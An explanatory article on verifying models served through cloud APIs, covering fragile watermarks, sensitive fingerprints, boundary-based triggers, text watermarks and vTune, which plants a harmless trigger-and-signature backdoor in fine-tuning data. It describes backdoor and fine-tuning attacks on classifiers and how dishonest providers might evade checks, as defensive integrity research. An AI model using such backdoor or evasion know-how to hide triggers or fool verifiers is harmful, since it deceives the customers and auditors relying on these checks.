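# Watermarks and fingerprints for verifying models served through cloud APIs

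## What it takes to check a model that someone else runs

In machine learning as a service, a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it over the internet. Customers send inputs to the company's API (application programming interface) and receive answers. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, stay on the company's machines. To check whether the company is running the promised model, a customer has only the answers and whatever evidence the company supplies.

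Watermarks and fingerprints are methods for learning about a model from its answers. Each consists of chosen inputs paired with one particular model's answers. Researchers first built them for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes and normally give the same input the same class every time. Language models and image generators vary their answers by design, so these methods are much harder to apply to them.

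### The service and its parties

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a simple case. A customer uploads a neural network, such as one that recognises faces for a building's entry system, to a cloud platform. The platform allocates hardware, opens an address for queries and charges for each query. The company that runs the model and answers requests is the provider, and the address at which it serves one named model is an endpoint. Whoever checks the endpoint is the verifier. Here the verifier is the model's owner, who kept a copy before uploading and can compare the endpoint's answers with those of the copy, which is called the reference model.

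The owner has reason to check the model because an attacker could alter its file on the way to the cloud or in storage, and a dishonest provider can read and rewrite it at will. He et al. make no assumption about who changes the weights or by how much. They do not address whether the provider runs the model's code faithfully, which is a matter for secure hardware.

Commercial services often involve more people. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the developer who made the model, an agent who markets it without seeing inside it, the provider, and the clients who send queries. Agents and clients have no copy of the weights, so they need someone to give them test inputs with the correct answers. In PublicCheck, an independent server that the parties trust provides these.

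If a language model's developer publishes the weights (an "open-weight" model), anyone with enough hardware can download them and run a reference copy. Outsiders do not have the weights of a closed model, so the verifier must rely on answers collected from the official endpoint. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of an intermediary, a reseller or gateway that claims to provide answers from another company's model. Without extra mechanisms, its customers cannot confirm that claim.

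### What can change, and who would want to know

Any unauthorised change to the weights counts as tampering. Providers are most tempted to compress the model, because storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) or deleting the less useful ones (pruning) saves memory and computing time. He and colleagues cite a case in which compression shrank an image classifier by a factor of 49 and reduced its accuracy by 0.33%, a loss that an owner paying for the full model would hardly notice.

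With substitution, the provider goes further and answers some or all requests with a different model from the one the customer is paying for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion weights but answers with the 70-billion version. They add that a provider might also reroute requests simply because one model is under heavy load.

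*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of model substitution by "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The team found 187 research papers that had used 17 of these services, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows that an endpoint differs from the official one but not why, and that a fingerprint matching another model supports a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it.

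An attacker may want to change a model's behavior rather than save money. For example, an attacker can fine-tune a road-sign classifier, training it further on new data, so that it misreads stop signs but stays accurate on other signs. An attacker can also add a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In one example from He and colleagues, a face classifier identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same person, so an entry system that relies on it would let them all in. Ordinary test inputs are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the attacker designs it not to affect them.

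Faults can also arise by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal user feedback, and its own evaluations missed the degradation.

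Developers of open-weight models have the same worry about other companies' endpoints. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for generating text. It then found widespread differences between third-party endpoints and its own, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It responded with a set of benchmarks for checking endpoints, which takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each.

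Researchers and auditors need to detect even changes the provider is entitled to make. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point to April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the model had become excessively agreeable, and reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had evaluated it a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

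### Why a hash from the provider proves nothing

The usual way to check a file is to compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with a known value. An API customer can't do this because they don't have the model file. The provider could report the hash, but a correct hash shows only that the provider knows it, not that the provider used that file to produce its answers. A provider that received the right file can keep it on disk, hash it or send it back on request, and still answer queries with a compressed copy. He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both reject provider-supplied hashes for this reason.

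Other labels from the provider have the same weakness. OpenAI's older API returns a field named `system_fingerprint`, which, according to the documentation, identifies the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt with fixed settings to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 values of this field. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, including names with a date, which many users take to mean a frozen version. No single value appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's answers. The variation may come only from differences in the serving stack, meaning the hardware, software, numerical precision and batching with which a provider runs a model. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field encodes. A changed value therefore doesn't prove that the weights changed, and users would still have to trust the provider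 that a constant value meant they hadn't.

### How a language model produces text

That leaves the answers themselves, which are partly random when they come from a language model. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the text is generated. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

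The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the softmax function. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Temperature is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
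|---|---|---|---|
| "sunny" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| "cold" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| "purple" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model and its scores are the same in both columns. At the lower temperature, "sunny" comes up 87% of the time instead of 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at zero, so APIs that accept a temperature of 0 usually switch to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

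Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. With top-k at 2 and a temperature of 1, "purple" drops out, and the probabilities of "sunny" and "cold" rise to 0.731 and 0.269. With top-p at 0.8, "sunny" and "cold" both remain at T = 1, but only "sunny" remains at T = 0.5, so the output is no longer random.

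Providers have a good reason to keep the randomness. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that searching for the most probable text made a language model repeat itself, while sampling from the full list of tokens made it incoherent. Very unlikely tokens are so numerous that together they come up too often. They proposed top-p sampling as a solution, and Anthropic describes using it for Claude, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999.

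Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

### What the verifier can see

Endpoints differ in how much of this process they expose.

| Level of access | What the verifier gets for each query |
|---|---|
| Label only | The likeliest class, from a classifier |
| Class probabilities | A probability for each class |
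| Text only | One sampled answer |
| Log-probabilities | The text, plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token and sometimes to a few alternatives |
| Provider cooperation | Evidence about the computation itself, such as a proof or a signed report from secure hardware |

A verifier needs fewer queries when the endpoint returns more information per query. For their classifier tests, He and colleagues needed fewer than ten inputs when the endpoint returned only a label, and fewer than three when it returned probabilities or several top labels. Log-probabilities similarly help with language models, because they reveal part of the distribution that the verifier would otherwise have to estimate from many samples.

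Providers decide whether customers can get log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues compared eleven API providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, three others for up to five, and two for a single token. The remaining four, including Anthropic, returned none. Providers also have a security reason to withhold them. After researchers used such outputs to reconstruct parts of closed models, several companies restricted the features involved.

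Customers cannot obtain evidence about the computation on their own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for language-model services and found 20 that customers or application developers could deploy alone, none of them cryptographic or hardware methods.

### False alarms and power

A single random answer rarely settles which model produced it, so the verifier needs a statistical test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that nothing is wrong. Cai and colleagues write it as an equality. For every prompt *x* that the verifier might send, each possible answer *y* has the same probability at the endpoint as under the promised model:

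$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{promised}}(y \mid x).$$

The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ for some prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats several kinds of API audit as two-sample problems, in which the verifier tests whether a batch of answers from the endpoint and a batch from the reference model could have come from the same distribution. The verifier measures how far apart the batches are and flags the endpoint if the distance passes a threshold.

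Such a test can flag an unaltered model or miss an altered one. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an unaltered model, and the verifier sets the threshold to keep this rate low, often at 5%. Power, also called the detection rate, is the probability that the test flags an altered model. The two figures need to be read together, since a test that flags every model has perfect power.

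More queries raise power because they shrink the random error in the verifier's measurements. Suppose the promised model answers some question "yes" half the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. With 25 answers, a test that keeps false alarms under 5% can flag the model only if at least 18 are yeses. The substitute gives that many about 15% of the time, so the test's power is about 15%. With 100 answers the power is about 62%, and with 400 it is about 99%. The random error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many. A dishonest provider can exploit this by using the substitute for only one request in ten. The difference in the endpoint's overall frequencies then shrinks to a tenth, and the verifier needs roughly a hundred times as many queries.

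The calculation is easier for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. If each test input independently has a 30% chance of exposing a change, ten inputs have a $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, chance of exposing it.

False alarms accumulate too. A customer who tests an honest endpoint every day at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Large numbers of queries also reveal unimportant differences, since the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities on different chips or in different batches. Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity, which also covers honest billing, allows for this by requiring the distance between the served and promised distributions to stay within a tolerance ε for every input. The contract specifies how to measure that distance. The strict equality above has no such tolerance, so a sensitive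 test of it will flag honest providers given enough queries.

### Integrity and ownership

An integrity check tests whether an endpoint serves exactly the promised model. Much of the work on watermarks and fingerprints instead addresses ownership, meaning whether someone else's model is derived from the developer's own. For example, a developer might suspect that a rival stole its model, fine-tuned it and put it on sale.

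Proving ownership and checking integrity call for opposite properties, according to a survey by Sun, Liu and colleagues, *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023). An integrity mark should break when someone flips even a few bits or lightly fine-tunes the model, while an ownership mark has to survive whatever a thief does to it. *VertMark* (2026), a watermarking method for language models, lists detectability after fine-tuning as a basic requirement, and Ristea and Mavroudis add pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs). A compressed copy will therefore still pass a check for a good ownership mark. This helps an owner find stolen copies, but a customer who paid for the uncompressed model can't use it to detect the substitution.

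In an ownership check, answers similar enough to the original model's are evidence of copying, whereas in an integrity check such as PublicCheck, a single answer that differs from the recorded one is enough to conclude that the model has been altered.

Both watermarks and fingerprints can be used to check a model's integrity or ownership. An owner plants a watermark by modifying the model, for example by training it to give preset answers to secret inputs. A fingerprint leaves the model unchanged and records how it already behaves on carefully chosen inputs. For integrity, a fragile watermark is a planted input-output pattern meant to break when someone alters the model. A sensitive fingerprint is a set of inputs and the original model's recorded answers, with the inputs chosen because small changes to the weights alter those answers. For ownership, the planted pattern or recorded behaviour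 must be durable, and an ownership fingerprint is a behavioural mark of this kind.

With language models, "watermark" has gained a third meaning, a statistical signal in generated text that lets someone recognise the text as machine-written. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) treats this as a separate problem because the signal concerns the origin of a passage, not of a model. Text watermarks are also little help in detecting model substitution because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a provider could put the same watermark on the output of several models.

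Watermarking changes a model before release, which may reduce its accuracy, and it is too late to watermark a model already in circulation. Fingerprints avoid both problems, but they are weaker evidence in an ownership dispute because, as Sun and colleagues observe, anyone who has the model can construct one. This hardly matters for an integrity check, since the verifier only needs to know which answers the original model gives, not prove who made it.

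## Watermarks planted in a model to reveal changes

With a fragile watermark, an owner can check a remote classifier by sending it a small set of images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before uploading the classifier, the owner chooses or generates a set of trigger inputs.
2. The owner settles the label for each trigger, either by training the classifier to give it or by recording the label that the classifier already gives.
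3. The owner uploads the classifier and keeps the triggers and their labels private.
4. Later, the owner sends the triggers to the endpoint and compares the returned labels with the stored ones. The owner treats a changed label as a sign of tampering.

The last step relies on an unaltered classifier repeating its labels.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates the first ownership watermarks for neural networks to 2017 and the first fragile ones to 2019. Some fragile schemes hide a hash of the model inside its own weights. Checking the hash requires reading the weights, so these schemes don't work through an API. For the schemes below, the verifier needs only the endpoint's answers.

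### How an ownership watermark differs

An ownership watermark can also use triggers with preset labels. In the general method described in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025), the owner trains the classifier on ordinary data and the trigger set together until it gives the preset label for nearly every trigger and still does about as well as before on normal inputs. Networks learn such triggers easily. In most of the combinations of scheme, trigger and network in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), the classifier gave the preset label for every trigger after training.

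This training makes the classifier confident about the triggers, so small changes to the weights rarely alter their labels. That helps an owner identify stolen copies, but detecting tampering requires triggers near the classifier's decision boundary.

Gao and colleagues also describe a 2024 "semi-fragile" scheme that accepts light changes such as pruning but flags backdoors. They note that its settings are hard to choose because the line between harmless and malicious changes varies by case.

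### Generating triggers without touching the weights

Training fragile triggers into a classifier can reduce its accuracy. One such scheme, from 2021, lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) avoid this loss in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a second network, a generator, to make the triggers.

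The owner draws 100 random vectors and assigns each one a label from a secret list. The generator turns each vector into an image, and the classifier labels the image. Training then adjusts the generator to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{cla}}(Y_{\text{fragile}}, Y_{\text{sk}}) + a \cdot \text{Var}(P).$$

The first term falls as the classifier's labels, $Y_{\text{fragile}}$, approach the secret ones, $Y_{\text{sk}}$. The second term measures how unevenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, *P*, over the classes, and *a* sets the weight of this term. Together, the two terms produce images that the classifier labels correctly by a narrow margin. For one such trigger, the winning class had a probability of 24.5%, and five others had between 14.6% and 14.9%. A trigger made without the second term got its label with 99.8% confidence.

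To check an endpoint, the owner calculates the share of triggers that still get their secret label. A share below 100% means that someone has modified the classifier.

Yin and colleagues tested the triggers by fine-tuning classifiers on data that contained a backdoor. In a demanding version, they changed only the last layer of the network. With *a* set to 100, an average of 56% of the triggers kept their labels in an 18-layer classifier, and with *a* at 800, 26% did. With *a* at 1, all of them did, so the owner would have missed the tampering. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an average of 68% of the triggers kept their labels over 60 rounds of fine-tuning. The highest figure was 97%, so the check would have caught the change in every round.

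The generated images don't look like photographs of anything, which makes them easy for a provider to spot and filter out.

### Turning ordinary images into triggers

*Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alters ordinary training images until a classifier's probabilities for them become even across classes. The method builds on the observation that a classifier repeatedly learns and forgets some images during training, and that its probabilities for these images are unusually even.

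If the classifier has *n* classes with probabilities $p_i$, the average probability is always $1/n$. The method reduces

$$D(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 p_i.$$

For ten classes, *D* is 0.81 when the classifier is certain of one class and 0 when all ten are equally likely. At each step, the method moves every pixel value slightly up or down, whichever lowers *D*. After up to 10,000 steps, the owner records the label that the classifier gives the final image. If even one label in the set later changes, the owner can declare the model altered.

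The team added random noise to all the weights to find the smallest detectable change. The table shows the standard deviation of the weakest noise they tried on each dataset, along with the results. The last column gives the distortion of the 2023 triggers as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher means less distortion.

| Dataset | Noise in weights | 2023 triggers that changed label | 2022 triggers that changed label | Ordinary images that changed label | PSNR |
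|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0001 | 82% | 0% | 0% | 25–29 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 70% | 2% | 0.05% | about 40 dB |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 56% | 1% | 2.1% | about 30 dB |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.0001 | 22% | 5% | 1.5% | 55 dB |

Even at the 22% rate on TinyImageNet, ten triggers would expose the noise about 92% of the time if they changed independently. The 2023 triggers were also more sensitive to gentle fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate tested, 50% to 83% of them changed label, compared with 12% to 38% of the 2022 triggers.

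A PSNR of 25 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 14 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the alterations to the MNIST digits are plainly visible. At 55 dB the typical change is about half a step, which is almost impossible to see. An API that accepts only ordinary image files could round away many changes that small, weakening the trigger.

Although the team describes the method as needing only the classifier's predicted probabilities, each step uses the gradient of *D*, meaning how *D* changes with each pixel value. An owner who has the weights can calculate this directly, but someone with only API access would have to estimate it from queries, which could take about 12,000 queries per step for a TinyImageNet picture. The reported speed of 10,000 steps in 160 seconds on one graphics card suggests that the team calculated gradients from the weights. The method therefore suits an owner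 preparing triggers before upload much better than a customer who never had the model.

Gao, Tang and Yin (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, use pairs of triggers, one on each side of a classifier's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels. A single trigger changes label only if the boundary moves past it, so it would miss a change to the weights that moved the boundary the other way.

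Neither of Yin's papers reports a false-alarm rate for an unaltered classifier on different hardware. The triggers are inputs whose top classes are almost tied, so small numerical differences between chips could change a label.

### Watermark or fingerprint?

Both of Yin's methods leave the weights unchanged, so by the usual definition they produce sensitive fingerprints. Yin and colleagues call them watermarks, and in the 2023 paper they class fingerprints as a kind of fragile watermark. Gao and colleagues likewise use "fragile model watermark" for both.

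In work on language models, "fingerprint" has taken on a broader meaning. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any method of identifying a model, including backdoors that an owner plants. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), for example, plants its fingerprints by modifying the weights. A method's name therefore doesn't reliably show whether it alters the model or whether its mark is meant to survive later changes.

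### Checking that a provider did the fine-tuning it sold

Sometimes a customer wants evidence that a model did change. Companies such as OpenAI and Mistral sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies a dataset and pays for access to a model trained on it. A dishonest provider could save money by skipping the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also warns that a provider might serve the base model, or a cheaper distilled copy, instead of the fine-tuned one.

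Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, propose vTune, a test in which the customer plants a harmless backdoor in the training data. The customer copies a small share of the examples, typically 0.5% (50 in a set of 10,000 recipes), and adds the same trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and the same signature phrase to the start of each copied answer. A language model writes both phrases so that they fit the subject but are very unlikely to occur by chance. The customer mixes the planted examples with the rest and sends everything to the provider. After fine-tuning, the customer sends the model prompts that end with the trigger and counts the answers that begin with the exact signature.

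The null hypothesis is that the provider did not train on the data and is guessing the signature. The test cautiously assumes that the provider knows which model wrote the signature, with what prompt and at what length. Its best guess is then the likeliest signature that model could write, which has a probability *p* of being right. If the customer sends *N* prompts and requires a share *r* of the answers to match, the probability of passing by guesswork is at most

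$$P(\text{pass}) \le 1 - \text{BinCDF}(rN - 1;\, N,\, p),$$

where BinCDF is the probability of getting at most $rN - 1$ matches in *N* independent tries. Across seven datasets, the estimates of *p* ranged from about $10^{-33}$ to $10^{-45}$.

The tries are not independent, because a provider that guessed the signature once could repeat it in every answer. Using *p* itself as the false-pass probability is safer, and *p* is tiny anyway. The team estimated *p* by sampling 1,600 signatures and taking the highest probability. The true maximum could be higher, so these figures are not guaranteed upper limits.

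Random sampling does little harm to this test. Suppose the signature has ten tokens and the fine-tuned model gives each one a probability of 0.99 when the trigger is present. The whole signature then appears in $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of answers, and the text after it can vary freely. A single signature is enough to convince the customer, because a model not trained to produce it would almost never write it. In the weakest result, for a Llama 2 model trained on Japanese news summaries, the signature appeared for 36% of the triggers. At that rate, ten queries have about a 99% chance of producing at least one signature. Random sampling is a bigger problem for fragile watermarks, which treat a changed answer as evidence of a changed model, because it often changes answers even when the model is the same.

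The planted response must still be likely under the provider's settings. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that earlier planted fingerprints for language models may fail when sampling settings vary.

In the other 13 combinations of model and dataset that Zhang, Pal and colleagues report in detail, the signature appeared for 60% to 100% of the triggers. They also bought fine-tuning from OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using two datasets of 1,500 examples, and every trigger produced the signature. The method adds about 1% to an honest provider's work, and ten queries were enough for the check in all their experiments.

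A missing signature is much weaker evidence, because an honest provider can fail the test when the customer has paid for only one pass through the data. When the team fine-tuned the small Gemma 2B model on mathematics problems, the signature appeared for none of the triggers after one pass, 2% after two and 58% after three.

A dishonest provider could try to find the planted examples and train on those alone. When GPT-4o was asked to look for unusual or repeating patterns, it found the planted examples in only one of eleven trials, in which they made up a tenth of a very small dataset. Ranking ten-word phrases by frequency worked better in two of the five datasets, reaching a planted example after including only 0.5% of the data. The researchers consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know what length of phrase to search for, but a provider could try several.

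The provider could also train on a random part of the data. With 50 planted examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of half, the team calculates that a provider would need to train on about 51% of the data to have an even chance of passing. This assumes that the model gives the signature only for planted examples it was trained on. Since the planted examples all share one trigger and one signature, a model might learn the pattern from a few and apply it to the rest. A random tenth of the data would contain about five planted examples, and five were enough to teach a model the backdoor in one of the team's experiments.

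A pass also doesn't show how long the provider trained the model, by what method, or whether it used the base model the customer chose. A signature that still appears months later doesn't show that the weights have stayed the same, because planted responses can survive changes to them. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that its planted responses survived quantisation and, in most cases, further fine-tuning on other data.

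### Watermarks in the text itself

Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, describe two ways to add a text watermark, which is a statistical bias in the choice of words. Some methods add it while the model is generating text. Others rewrite the finished text, for example by swapping synonyms. This works even on the output of a closed model.

In a common version of the first approach, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes from one position to the next. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 300 tokens should contain about 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A count of 180 or more would occur by chance about once in 3,000 texts.

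Developers usually design this signal to survive editing, so a forger can change a few words to reverse the meaning of a passage, and the watermark will still attribute it to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a scheme called Cocktail, which puts two signals into every token. The lists for the robust signal depend only on the preceding token, so an edit changes just a few of them. The lists for the fragile signal depend on all the preceding text, so an edit changes every list after it. The detector rates the text intact if both signals are strong and tampered if only the robust signal is strong. If the robust signal is weak, it reports no watermark.

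The team tested Cocktail on text from two small models, which they edited by replacing random tokens or reversing the sentiment. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of the edited texts. Each of the four single-signal watermarks in the comparison flagged at most 23.1%. Changes near the end of a text are harder to catch because few lists come after them.

In Cocktail, "tampered" means that someone edited the text after the model produced it. The detector uses only the text and the keys, and the signals come from the sampling software rather than the weights. Like other text watermarks, Cocktail would therefore miss a model substitution if the provider kept the same software and keys. If the provider changed the keys but not the model, a detector with the old keys would find no watermark.

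A watermark can also pass from one model to another when the second is trained on the first's marked output, as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes. Finding such a watermark in a model's answers is evidence about its training data, but its weights may be entirely different from the original model's.

Some developers train a watermark into the weights, which ties it more closely to a particular model. Phan and colleagues note that fine-tuning the model or merging it with another can weaken the watermark, and that a verifier may need to combine evidence from many outputs to detect it.

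## Test inputs chosen to react to small changes in a classifier

Sensitive fingerprints for classifiers differ mainly in how the owner searches for test inputs. The earliest method searches for inputs where the output changes fastest as the weights change. Later methods search for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, or for inputs that modified copies of the classifier classify differently from the original.

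### Sensitive samples

Zecheng He and colleagues introduced sensitive-sample fingerprinting in 2018 and published a conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, in 2019. They treat the classifier as a function $f(W, x)$ that uses weights $W$ to turn an image $x$ into a list of class probabilities. If someone changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the best test image is the one that maximizes the difference between $f(W + \Delta w, x)$ and $f(W, x)$.

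The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$ in advance. For a small change, however, the probability of class *i* moves by approximately

$$f_i(W + \Delta w, x) - f_i(W, x) \approx \left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w.$$

The gradient $\partial f_i / \partial W$ lists how fast that probability changes with each weight. He and colleagues define an image's sensitivity as the sum of the squares of all these rates:

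$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\| \frac{\partial f_i(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\|^2.$$

A high *S* makes a visible change likely but not certain. If $\Delta w$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to *S*. But a particular $\Delta w$ can be at right angles to the gradient, and then the output barely changes.

The owner makes a test image by applying projected gradient ascent to a natural one. At each step, the owner calculates how *S* changes with each pixel, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises *S*, and clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255. The process stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has moved too far from the original. In a test on photographs of faces, *S* rose steeply and then levelled off while faint artefacts built up, so the stopping point is a compromise between sensitivity and a natural look.

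He and colleagues calculated *S* for the last layer's weights only, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. For a last layer with two classes, *S* has a simple form. If the classes have probabilities *p* and $1 - p$, and *h* is the list of values entering the layer, then (leaving aside the bias terms)

$$S = 4p^2(1-p)^2 \, \|h\|^2.$$

With the same *h*, an image at *p* = 0.5 is about 640 times as sensitive as one at *p* = 0.99. The ascent can therefore raise *S* by making the classifier less certain, or it can make *h* larger. The increase in *h* probably explains why the test images for a one-layer face classifier, where *h* is the image itself, came out brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum. A larger *h* makes the probabilities move further, but the label changes only if another class becomes the most probable.

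### Covering the neurons

A test that uses a single sensitive image can miss changes to some weights. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. The weights leading out of a neuron multiply its output, so when that output is zero, a small change to them has no effect on the classifier's answer for that image.

He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidate images and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They start with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten face images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. An attacker who made small changes only to weights leading out of the other 800 neurons would have gone undetected with those images.

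The team tested the method on classifiers that they had tampered with in several ways:

- They put a backdoor into a 16-layer face classifier, which then misclassified every face that carried the trigger.
- They fine-tuned a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs, in one version as any other sign and in another as a 100 km/h speed limit.
- They stored the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier in 8 bits instead of 32, which reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%.

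Two sensitive images detected the backdoor and both traffic-sign attacks at least 99.8% of the time from the labels alone. Two ordinary images detected the first traffic-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. Compression was harder to detect. The detection rate was 50% with one sensitive image, 85% with two and 99.5% with six.

Wang and colleagues also found that sensitive samples were worse at detecting compression than backdoors, although they compressed by pruning. They suggest that pruning removes weights with little activation, and that the samples rely on much the same signal. An image chosen because it reacts to influential weights would then be of little use for detecting the removal of the others.

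### Inputs near a decision boundary

When an API returns only a label, a test image can reveal a change to the model only if the change alters that image's label. Researchers therefore looked for images close to a decision boundary.

A classifier with one weight shows why inputs near the decision boundary react to small changes. Suppose it measures an image's brightness *x* on a scale from 0 to 1 and labels the image "day" if $2x$ is greater than 1, and "night" otherwise. The boundary is at *x* = 0.5. Raising the weight by 1%, to 2.02, moves the boundary to about 0.495. An image with a brightness of 0.499 changes from "night" to "day", but an image at 0.3 stays "night" unless the weight exceeds about 3.33.

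If the weight instead falls by 1%, the boundary moves up to about 0.505. The image at 0.499 keeps its label, so it would not reveal the change, but one at 0.501 changes from "day" to "night". This is why Gao and colleagues place paired triggers on either side of a boundary.

A real image has thousands of pixels and the boundary is a complicated surface, so the owner has to search for points near it. *PublicCheck* does this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code alter features such as texture or colour tone. For an image with code *z*, the method looks for the smallest change $\Delta z$ that gives the rebuilt image a different label:

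$$\min \|\Delta z\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(De(z + \Delta z)) \neq f(De(z)),$$

where *De* is the decoder. It then draws random changes close to this one, which produces images on both sides of the boundary, and discards any that look too unlike other images of their class.

The spread of the random changes determines how close the images lie to the boundary. At the narrowest spread tested, a single image exposed tampering 65% of the time. Making one for CIFAR-10 took about 8 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. At the widest spread, making an image took 0.6 seconds, but it exposed tampering only 30% of the time.

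For public verification, the developer gives the model and some sample data to the trusted server, which trains the autoencoder and builds a large pool of test images. Each client gets a few test images and uses them once, so a provider that has recorded one client's queries can't replay the right answers to another client.

In Wang and colleagues' main tests of PublicCheck, five images were enough to detect every backdoored and pruned classifier. With two images, PublicCheck detected a pruned CIFAR-10 classifier 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for sensitive samples and under 10% for random training images. With one image, it detected pruning more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-100 but only 57% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the more complex decision boundary that comes with more classes.

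### Ties between several classes

An image can also sit where many boundaries meet. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, search for images on which the *K* likeliest classes are tied. They change the pixels of a natural image, within a small limit, to maximise the partial entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} p_i \log p_i,$$

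where $p_i$ is the probability of class *i*. For *K* of three or more, *H* is highest when each of the *K* classes has a probability of $1/K$ and the rest have none.

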